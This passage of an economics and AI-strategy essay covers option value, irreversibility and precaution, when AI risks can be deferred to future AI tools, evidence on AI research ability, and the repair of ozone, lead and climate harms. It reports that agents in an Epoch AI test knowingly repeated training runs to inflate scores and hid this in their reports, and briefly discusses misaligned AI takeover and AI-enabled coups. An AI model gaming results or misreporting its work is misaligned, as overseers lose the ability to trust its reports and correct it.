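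The OECD also warns against adding quasi-option value as a separate benefit. A planner who has compared 7 for waiting with 5 for release has already counted it, so adding 6 to the 7 would count it twice. Quasi-option value is a reason to compare complete plans, including plans to wait and learn. To avoid the same double counting, it should not be used to multiply a harm by an extra factor for permanence.

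### A second option value

Business economists also use the term "option value" for a closely related figure. In the theory of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, it is what a firm gains from being able to postpone an investment, compared with having to decide now or never. In the technology example, the choice is worth 5 if it must be made now or never and 7 if it can wait, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 2. Quasi-option value is 6 because it measures how much more waiting is worth with learning than without it.

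Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and the quasi-option value were equivalent. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), he later conceded that they are equal only in special cases. The 2015 paper reworks Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes a product whose price may rise or fall. The firm can expect 600 if it builds now, 773 if it waits to see the price, and 545 if it commits now to building next period. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the gain from waiting over building now, which is 173. The quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over committing now to building next period, which is about 227.

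Either figure can lead to the right decision, but confusing the two could cause a mistake. The OECD's own formula for quasi-option value gives 2 in the technology example. A government that compared this 2 with the immediate gain of 4 would release the technology when it should wait.

### What if the answer comes too late?

The value of waiting depends on how likely researchers are to learn the truth. If they have a probability *q* of finding it within the year, waiting is worth 7*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 6*q*. This is more than the 5 from releasing the technology now only if *q* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks the research has an even chance of success should therefore release the technology now, even though the harm would be permanent.

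Research can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a safety test catches 80 per cent of harmful technologies but also fails 10 per cent of good ones. If the government waits for the test and releases only what passes, it can expect

0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.1

Waiting for a test that sounds fairly reliable is barely better than releasing now. The test's errors remove almost all of the advantage of waiting, mostly because a fifth of the harmful technologies would still get through.

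The answer also has to arrive while acting on it can still help. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that fills with algae because of nutrients from sewage. If people stop the pollution early, the lake trout may recover, although this can take many years. If they stop it later, another species may have taken the trout's place, and the trout may not return even when the water is almost as clean as before.

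Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if failing to act in it would make acting later not worthwhile, whatever people learned in the meantime. In such a period, the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for controlling the pollution, because new knowledge is useless to anyone who has not acted. The definition depends on economics as well as biology, so the trout could die out without making the period critical if the authority had other reasons to clean up the lake later.

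The result is less clear before the critical period. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, the authority may be able to learn what it needs and still act in time, so the prospect of learning can weaken the case for acting now. Fisher and Hanemann expect that this prospect will usually favour control, but they say only case studies can settle the question.

The same timing matters for a new technology. Suppose a technology can no longer be withdrawn two years after its release, because other industries depend on it by then. If researchers will know within a year whether it is harmful, the government can release it now, and the last row of the table applies, with an expected value of 11. If they need three years, the first row applies, with an expected value of 5.

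### When expected learning favours less caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to allow a release, and when benefits rise in direct proportion to the scale of an activity. But many decisions are about how much to do, such as how fast to expand an industry whose waste may be dangerous. For these, expecting to learn more can have two opposing effects. It makes flexibility more valuable, which favours doing less now. It also means that people will be able to respond better if the danger turns out to be real, which can make holding back now less important.

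In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein proposed a test for which effect is stronger. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that we start with the best future people can expect, given how much they do today and what they will believe about the danger tomorrow. We then work out how much one extra unit of activity today improves or worsens that future, and how this amount changes with tomorrow's beliefs.

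Better information spreads those beliefs out, because people become more confident either that the danger is real or that it isn't. If the effect of the extra unit is a concave function of beliefs (its graph bends downwards), this spread lowers the average effect, so people who expect to learn should do less today. If the function is convex (its graph bends upwards), they should do more.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) turned this into a condition on people's attitudes to risk. For small risks, the function is concave if "absolute prudence" is more than twice "absolute risk aversion". Risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them put something aside. If *u* is the utility that a person gets from consumption, the condition is

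−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2 × (−*u*″/*u*′)

In one standard family of utility functions, a single number γ determines both risk aversion and prudence. At a consumption level of *x*, risk aversion is γ/*x* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*x*, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Someone with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to a bet with an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption, and anyone in this family who would refuse the bet has a higher γ. In Gollier and colleagues' model, the prospect of learning gives these more cautious people a reason to be less careful today, which is awkward for the precautionary argument.

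Narain and colleagues think that economists have made too much of such exceptions. They show that Gollier and colleagues' condition guarantees the usual result but isn't required for it. They also point out that doing more today is the more flexible choice when today's decision sets an upper limit on what people can do tomorrow. After these corrections, they find only two kinds of real exception, which they consider rather special and probably unimportant in practice.

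The second of these claims is less convincing than the first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the usual result holds more widely than economists had thought, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. In the standard family of utility functions, these people also have a high γ, and economists often assume values above 1. A planner deciding how fast to expand a risky industry therefore can't assume that the prospect of better science is a reason to go slowly. The 1974 papers give firmer support for that reasoning when the decision is whether to permit an irreversible release.

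### Money sunk in precautions

Precautions can be irreversible too. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Robert Pindyck notes that firms cannot recover most of what they invest but can often delay investing until they know more. Governments are in the same position when they pay for safety. If a government builds a factory for protective equipment and the expected pandemic never comes, it cannot recover the construction cost.

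Suppose a danger would do 20 units of harm next year if it is real, and the probability that it is real is 0.3. A defence costs 4 units. If the government builds the defence now, it prevents an expected harm of 6 at a cost of 4, for a gain of 2. This looks like a good reason to build it. But if the government can wait until it knows whether the danger is real and still finish the defence in time, it will spend the 4 units only when it needs to. Its expected gain is then

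0.3 × (20 − 4) = 4.8

The chance to learn is now a reason to delay the precaution, just as it was earlier a reason to delay the technology. Whether the government should wait depends on how well a late defence works. If it prevents a share *s* of the harm, waiting is worth 0.3 × (20*s* − 4), which is more than 2 only if *s* is above about 53 per cent. If the danger is a disease that would kill most of its victims before a factory could open, the government should build one now and accept that it will probably waste the money.

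Both kinds of irreversibility often occur together. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes two thresholds that guide policy in such cases, one environmental and one economic. The risk of permanent damage favours more conservation, and sunk costs favour less. Climate policy is the standard example. The OECD notes that governments may regret unrecoverable spending if warming turns out to be mild, and permanent warming if it turns out to be severe. Warming also continues while they wait, so delay does more harm than the calculation for the forest suggests.

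### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turned the economists' argument into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should "purchase" an option to prevent it later. This can mean refusing a permit for a few years or limiting an activity while research continues, as well as spending money. Sunstein sees the principle as a more precise version of the idea behind several treaties, including the 1992 Rio Declaration, which mentions threats of irreversible damage.

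He also proposes a separate principle for catastrophic harms. People sometimes fail to appreciate how bad a catastrophic loss would be, even after allowing for its low probability. Politicians may delay because the costs of precautions come now and the benefits much later. These arguments depend on the size of a harm and how institutions work, so they would also apply to a catastrophe that people could eventually recover from.

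On climate change, Sunstein cites the American judge Richard Posner, who argues that modest emissions cuts now buy an option to slow or stop global warming later at a lower cost. Part of the saving could come from new technology that the cuts encourage. Posner would apply similar reasoning to other possible catastrophes, including some that genetically modified crops might cause.

The main objection is that precautions can cause irreversible harms of their own. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which bring a risk of permanent contamination. Cutting emissions also requires spending money on equipment, and that money cannot be recovered. Some economists have concluded that uncertainty is therefore a reason to invest less in cutting emissions. Fisher, who helped develop the theory, has written that it is unclear in the abstract whether the argument supports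 a stricter or looser climate policy.

Sunstein accepts the objection and describes such problems as involving "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He answers that regulators have to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. For climate change, he thinks the permanent losses from warming are large enough to justify the permanent costs of cutting emissions.

This answer is reasonable, but it makes the principle weaker than its name suggests. Regulators cannot follow the principle by avoiding irreversible harm if every option carries some. They can only use it as a reminder to include the value of learning when they compare their options, and he gives no general figure for how large the resulting premium should be. In the technology example, the government should give up no more than 6 units to keep its choice open. If waiting a year would mean giving up 7, the principle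 gives no reason to wait, even though the possible harm is just as permanent.

### When people can learn only by using the technology

So far, we have assumed that researchers can study the technology while the government keeps it off the market. Fisher and Hanemann call their version of this assumption very important. It is often reasonable for a forest, because botanists can study a wild plant without anyone building on its habitat. It is less reasonable for a new technology whose effects depend on how millions of people use it.

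In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs to change. By the time they know, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

In the example, waiting is worth only 1 if people can learn nothing without using the technology. Releasing it now is worth 5, so the government should go ahead, even though release has a 30 per cent chance of causing permanent harm. The quasi-option value disappears because delay no longer brings any knowledge. Fisher and Hanemann note that the case for controlling an activity weakens if people can learn about its consequences only by letting it continue. The case strengthens if the control itself produces useful knowledge.

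The dilemma can also lead a government to refuse something good. If the possible harm were 40 units instead of 20, release would be worth 4 + 7 − 12 = −1, and the government would not allow it. It would then never find out whether the technology was harmful, even though it had a 70 per cent chance of being good.

A trial can help if it is small and its harm stays small. Suppose the government allows a tenth of the full release in the first year, learns the truth from it, and then either extends the release to everyone or goes no further. With a possible harm of 20, this is worth

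0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8

That is nearly as good as learning without any release. With a possible harm of 40, the trial is worth 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 7 = 6.2, so a technology the government would otherwise have refused is well worth trying. When the possible harm is 20, the trial, like research, beats full release only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of revealing the truth.

Some harms do not stay in proportion to the size of the trial. An engineered organism that can spread by itself may do as much damage after escaping from one field as it would after a national release. If a trial on a tenth of the full scale could cause the whole harm of 20, it would be worth

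0.1 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.4

A small trial of this kind is much worse than full release, because the government takes the entire risk for a tenth of the early benefit. It would do better to seek evidence without a release, such as from tests in a sealed laboratory.

Another option is to make the technology easier to withdraw. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can switch it off if users discover a serious problem before the harm spreads beyond its control, but a company that has published the weights cannot. In the example, being able to withdraw the technology before it does harm raises the value of release from 5 to 11, so that ability is worth up to 6 units if people can learn only from use. A year of successful research, if it were possible, would be worth only 2, because the government would lose the first year's benefit of 4 while it waited.

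## Which problems can be left for better tools to solve?

Waiting can bring better tools as well as better information. Some people who expect superintelligence would therefore leave most of the dangers of new technology for it to deal with, and work now only on making superintelligence itself safe.

### The case for working only on alignment

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims that people intend it to have, and misaligned if it pursues other aims. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse describe an argument for deferral that runs roughly as follows:

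1. Many of the other problems that people expect from advanced AI, such as disputes over resources in space, will arise only after someone has built superintelligence.
2. If the superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take control, and all preparation for the other problems will have been wasted.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems.
4. People should therefore work on alignment now and leave the rest until later.

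Early work on space law is worth almost nothing, however likely alignment is to succeed. If alignment fails, the work is worth nothing because humanity will no longer be in charge. If alignment succeeds, much better work will soon replace the early work.

The argument ranks alignment first because nobody can leave it to an aligned superintelligence, which will not exist until someone has solved the problem. Alignment is meant to prevent an irreversible harm, the permanent loss of human control, but the ranking does not depend on that irreversibility.

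MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for better tools. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, paying more people to search for new drugs by hand has limited value, because their work helps only in the years before AI would have found the same drugs. As an invented example, suppose that chemists who start today would find a treatment in six years, and that it would save 1,000 lives a year. They save 2,000 lives if AI would have found the treatment in year eight, but none if AI would have found it in year five, since they could not have prevented the deaths before then.

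### When deferral fails

The argument fails if a problem arrives before the tool that could solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a group inside a government or an AI company, which might seize control of a country using AI well short of superintelligence. They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because a takeover is easier when the AI systems are helping people who already have some power. Better AI would not fix this afterwards, since the people who had seized power would control that too.

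Sometimes people can delay the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a while. People could then use superintelligence to work out the hard questions of how to govern space settlement before it began. Diplomats would still have to negotiate the agreement itself early.

The best chance to deal with some other problems comes before they arise. Fisher and Hanemann describe a critical period in which failing to act makes later action not worthwhile, and something similar happens in politics when governments are setting precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and they note that the last important one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. New rules that lasted as long would still be in force when companies could mine asteroids. It is less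 certain that the rules would survive once companies could profit from breaking them, since hardly anyone has been able to profit from breaking the old treaty.

Institutions can also change more slowly than AI improves. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, and finding a replacement can take months or longer. Whoever holds these posts when superintelligence arrives will have a large say in what people use it for. Voters and company boards who want responsible people in charge at that point have to choose them beforehand.

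Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of getting all of it.

To see why both sides might sign, let the value of a share be its square root, so that each extra slice matters less than the one before. Suppose one country has a 20 per cent chance of winning and the other has an 80 per cent chance, and they agree to split everything in those proportions:

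| | Without a deal | With a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker country, before the race ends | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| Stronger country, before the race ends | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| Stronger country, after it has won | 1 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

Both countries gain from agreeing to the deal before either has won, but the winner would later lose by keeping it. This also weakens the example, because a winner with superintelligence might be able to break its promise without punishment. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such commitments are very hard to make credible. An early agreement does little unless it includes a means of enforcement that the winner cannot remove.

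Early work can also affect when AI tools arrive, who can use them and how they behave. If researchers collect good data on a problem now, developers may be able to train an AI system for it a few months sooner, which could be enough for the tool to arrive before the harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public, and they urged governments to revise the rules and start training staff. Developers also write specifications for how their models should behave, which could settle in advance what an AI system does if a president gives it an order that may conflict with the constitution.

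Despite these exceptions, MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can wait. They expect nanotechnology to come late and see limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having at least a few people develop expertise. They also list it among potentially highly destructive technologies, so their reason for waiting is not that the harm would be mild.

### Strategy research just in time

Researchers face a similar choice about which questions to study. In February 2026 Lizka Vaintrob, of the research organisation Forethought, published *Which questions can't we punt?* with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI strategy, the study of how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI. They argue that the field has more open questions than today's researchers have time for, and that AI will eventually do far more of this work than people can. They conclude that researchers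 should concentrate on what people need to know before then.

They suggest that the early period ends a month or two after capacity for strategy research reaches a hundred times its present level, when a year of today's work would take less than four days. They roughly guess that this is five years away, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15 years.

They would postpone most work on laws for living alongside superintelligent agents, on the terms of deals with AI systems, and on coups that only very powerful AI would make possible. They would also postpone dividing up galaxies, which seems to conflict with MacAskill and Moorhouse's wish to start on space governance now. The two positions are compatible if the first is about who gets which galaxy, which nobody has to decide soon, and the second is about who gets to decide, which a treaty may soon affect.

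Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar would also postpone some research on aligning superintelligence, even though a failure of alignment could be permanent. They think much of this research can wait when it assumes that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, or tries to plan for agents of almost unlimited intelligence. They expect somewhat better AI to come first and to help with the work. They would still have people study the risks from those earlier systems now, and try to make the systems safe enough to work on the later problems.

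This plan relies on AI improving in steps. If a company went from today's models to superintelligence within weeks, it would need the postponed research immediately, and the extra research capacity would arrive too late to produce it. Vaintrob and the others recommend doing a little early work on postponed questions, partly in case they have misjudged what can wait. A planner who seriously doubts that the help will arrive in time has reason to do more.

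### How a permanent harm can wait

A planner can therefore believe that one harm is the worst and still work on another first. Today's budget should depend on how much of the danger comes before the tool is ready. Suppose a permanent harm has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year until a new tool ends the danger for good. Work done today would cut the yearly chance by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent. The table shows how much that work lowers the total chance of the harm, in percentage points.

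| Tool ready after | If the danger exists already | If the danger begins in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0.48 | 0 |
| 15 years | 1.31 | 0.48 |

The harm is equally permanent throughout the table, but the work is worth almost nine times as much if the tool takes 15 years to arrive rather than 1.5. If the danger has not yet begun, the work is worth nothing unless the tool takes more than ten years.

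The planner needs to be right about when the tool will be ready. Starting early on a repairable harm when there was no need to wastes some money, but if the planner defers work on a permanent harm and the tool is late, any harm done in the meantime can't be repaired.

### How good is AI at research?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the tools to come quickly because AI research effort can grow much faster than human research effort, which they estimate grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Each year, AI systems become about ten times cheaper to run and companies increase the computing power for running them about 2.5-fold, so AI labour could grow 25-fold a year. If AI research effort comes to equal that of all human researchers and keeps growing at this rate, total research effort will reach a hundred times the human level about 17 months later.

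The non-profit METR, which tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff reviewed internal performance data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The earlier period used for comparison was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

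The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI research from continuing over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the research that produces still better AI, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Superintelligence within a year would be near the early end of Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar's range,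 and would leave very little time for anything that has to happen before it.

These estimates measure how fast AI is improving, but a planner also needs to know which parts of research it does well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models choose good experiments. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or expert decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran every experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

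Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each model needed to reach a given score with how much the best expert on that problem needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

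The acceleration disappears if we measure the quality of the models' final results and ignore how much computing they used. On that measure, Jaffe and Sherburn find a steady doubling every 14.6 months since 2023. Their test problems had quick feedback and answers that are easy to check. They also chose the problems themselves, so they did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

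*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test set by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training an AI model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither tested model had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

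GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. It also made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after accounting for this. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still failed to match its results. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than models would have a year earlier.

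The agents' reports were also misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final entries of the newest models they tested, but in their set-up the model that chose the experiments could not run any itself.

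*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Models also do worse when a task depends on judgement. In its latest round of tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

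*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement about AI safety by asking them to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests treat human choices as the right answer, so they would mark down a model that had better ideas than the researchers.

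On this evidence, the safest problems to leave for better tools are those whose answers people can check. If an AI system proposes a bad drug, a trial should show that it doesn't work. Much of alignment is harder to check. Baig and colleagues note that detecting deception in a model requires correctly judging what it believes and intends, and that much safety research has to forecast the risks from systems that do not yet exist. The agents in Epoch AI's test overstated their success. If an agent did the same on an alignment problem that was hard to check, it might convince a company to build a misaligned superintelligence, and the company might discover the mistake only when it could no longer correct it.

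This weakens the case for leaving the alignment of superintelligence to later AI, but does not refute it, because the models are improving quickly and the 17-percentage-point gap between Fable 5 and human researchers may soon close. The gap also suggests that research on how to check AI's safety work should not wait, because people will need it as soon as they start to rely on that work.

### From research to repair

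An AI system that is excellent at research may still not be able to repair a harm quickly, because research is only one part of a repair. In an epidemic, for example, designing a vaccine might take 200 days, and testing, manufacturing and delivering it another 400. If AI made the design work a hundred times faster, the whole response would take 402 days instead of 600, and even faster design could save at most two more days. If the disease killed the same number of people every day, deaths during the response would fall by only about a third.

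MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up unevenly. Progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are expensive or take a long time, as in drug development. This limits their example of work to defer, which is searching for drug candidates by hand. AI may soon make that search pointless, but the candidates it finds will still have to go through trials. More laboratories and patients ready for trials would be more useful if AI produced many new drugs, so a planner could defer the search and pay for trial sites now.

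MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to bring rapid growth in industry as well as in research, which would make later repairs easier. But a design for better protective masks saves nobody until a factory makes the masks, and the factory needs machines, power and supplies. Planners therefore have to allow time for production as well as research.

Institutions may be slower still. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers could have offered more options, but the leaders would still have had to understand the advice, trust it and agree on what to do.

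Some repairs also need the consent of people who may refuse. A vaccine protects people willing to take it, and cleaning up a river that crosses a border usually requires both countries to cooperate. If a group has used AI to seize a country, the people who would have to agree to the repair are the ones who did the damage. A superintelligence might find a way to restore the old balance of power, but its owners would have no reason to use it for that.

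## How well have later tools repaired technological harm?

Anyone who leaves a danger to later tools is predicting that those tools will be able to repair the harm. The historical record for checking such predictions is short and uneven. For each of the five harms below, this section describes what people restored, how long it took and what they did not recover. Repair is well advanced in two cases, has just begun in one and is mostly still to come in the other two.

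### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. These gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that first limited CFCs and similar chemicals and later banned most of them, and industry switched to substitutes. By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

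The ozone layer is recovering without any tool to repair it. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer recovers by itself once the chlorine is gone, and people only had to stop adding more. Recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. If present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 values by about 2040 outside the polar regions, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

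These dates come from the 2022 edition of the UN-backed scientific assessment. The full 2026 edition will appear at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026) ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA's scientists attribute the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. They estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak.

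The Antarctic ozone hole's recovery could still be delayed. After 2010, emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 rose unexpectedly, and scientists suspected unreported production. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the extra gas had probably done very little damage by then, and credited atmospheric monitoring with detecting such a small change. If producers had put most of the gas into foam, which releases it slowly, and took ten years to stop making it, recovery would be delayed by about two years.

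A legal exemption may matter more. The treaty does not restrict chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. Use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) estimates that about 3.6 per cent escapes. If that continues, the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes could come 7 years later (range 6 to 11). At their November 2026 meeting, governments discussed new monitoring stations for regions that have few, but could not agree on how to run them.

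People who develop skin cancer before the ozone layer recovers bear the interim loss. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated that, even with the stricter limits governments had adopted by 1992, skin cancer rates would peak almost 10 per cent higher than they would have been without ozone depletion. They expected the peak about sixty years after ozone reached its lowest level, because the disease often follows decades of exposure. Prevention achieved far more than this repair will. In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues found that uncontrolled CFC use would have destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

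### Leaded petrol

In 1923 American petrol stations began selling fuel with a lead additive that stopped engines from knocking. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, and public health experts objected to its sale. Ethanol, which was already available, also prevented knocking. Even so, Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

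Removing the source worked well for children born afterwards. In the late 1970s, American children aged one to five averaged about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and the average is now below 1. Other sources of lead remain, including old paint, badly run battery recycling and the fuel of many small aircraft.

Removing lead from petrol did much less for people who had already grown up. Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 points per person. For people born between 1966 and 1970, the average was 5.9 points. The exact totals are uncertain because there were no national blood surveys before 1976, so they inferred earlier exposure from how much leaded petrol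 Americans used.

The drug succimer can remove some lead from the blood, but it did not undo the harm from lead in a trial that Walter Rogan and colleagues reported in 2001. They gave 780 young children with moderately high lead levels either succimer or a placebo. Three years after treatment began, the children who took succimer did no better on tests of intelligence or behaviour than those who took the placebo, even though the drug had lowered their blood lead.

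Some of the lead itself is still around. Britain ended general sales of leaded petrol at the end of 1999, but in 2021 Eléonore Resongles and colleagues attributed up to 40 per cent of the lead in London's airborne particles to old petrol. Traffic and wind keep lifting it from roads and soil.

### Cooling the planet again

With ozone and lead, the main step was to stop adding to the damage. Some climate plans also require removing carbon dioxide from the air, because they allow global warming to pass 1.5°C, the lower limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement, before bringing the temperature back down. Climate scientists call this an overshoot.

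In principle this can work, because the temperature depends closely on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Cooling it by a tenth of a degree would therefore take roughly

0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes

of removal. People were removing about 2.2 billion tonnes a year when the second *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report came out in 2024, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. At that rate, and with no further emissions to cancel out, each tenth of a degree would take a century. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the gas from the air, accounted for only about 1.3 million tonnes.

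In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues examined what such cooling could restore. Compared with holding temperatures steady, lowering them would reduce long-term risks and slow the loss of ice. But the world would still differ from one that had never passed the limit. They estimate that each century spent above 1.5°C commits the world to about 40 centimetres of extra sea-level rise by 2300. Species that die out during the overshoot will not come back.

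The temperature may not come down as planned either, because warming could turn out worse than expected, for instance if thawing soils release more carbon. Schleussner and colleagues conclude that insuring against this alone would require the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and they doubt that building so much is feasible.

Others worry that the prospect of removal weakens efforts to cut emissions now. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on it a high-stakes gamble in 2016, because if it fails, later generations will already be committed to the warming. A simple example shows how much depends on the estimate of success. Suppose a harm would cost 100 units. People can prevent it now for 30, or wait and pay 10 for a repair that works with probability *p*. The expected cost of waiting is

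10 + 100 × (1 − *p*)

Waiting has the lower expected loss only if *p* is above 0.8. A planner who believes that *p* is 0.9 expects to lose 20 units and waits. If *p* is actually 0.6, the expected loss is 50 units. If people would also lose 15 units in the interim, whether or not the repair worked, waiting would make sense only if *p* were above 0.95.

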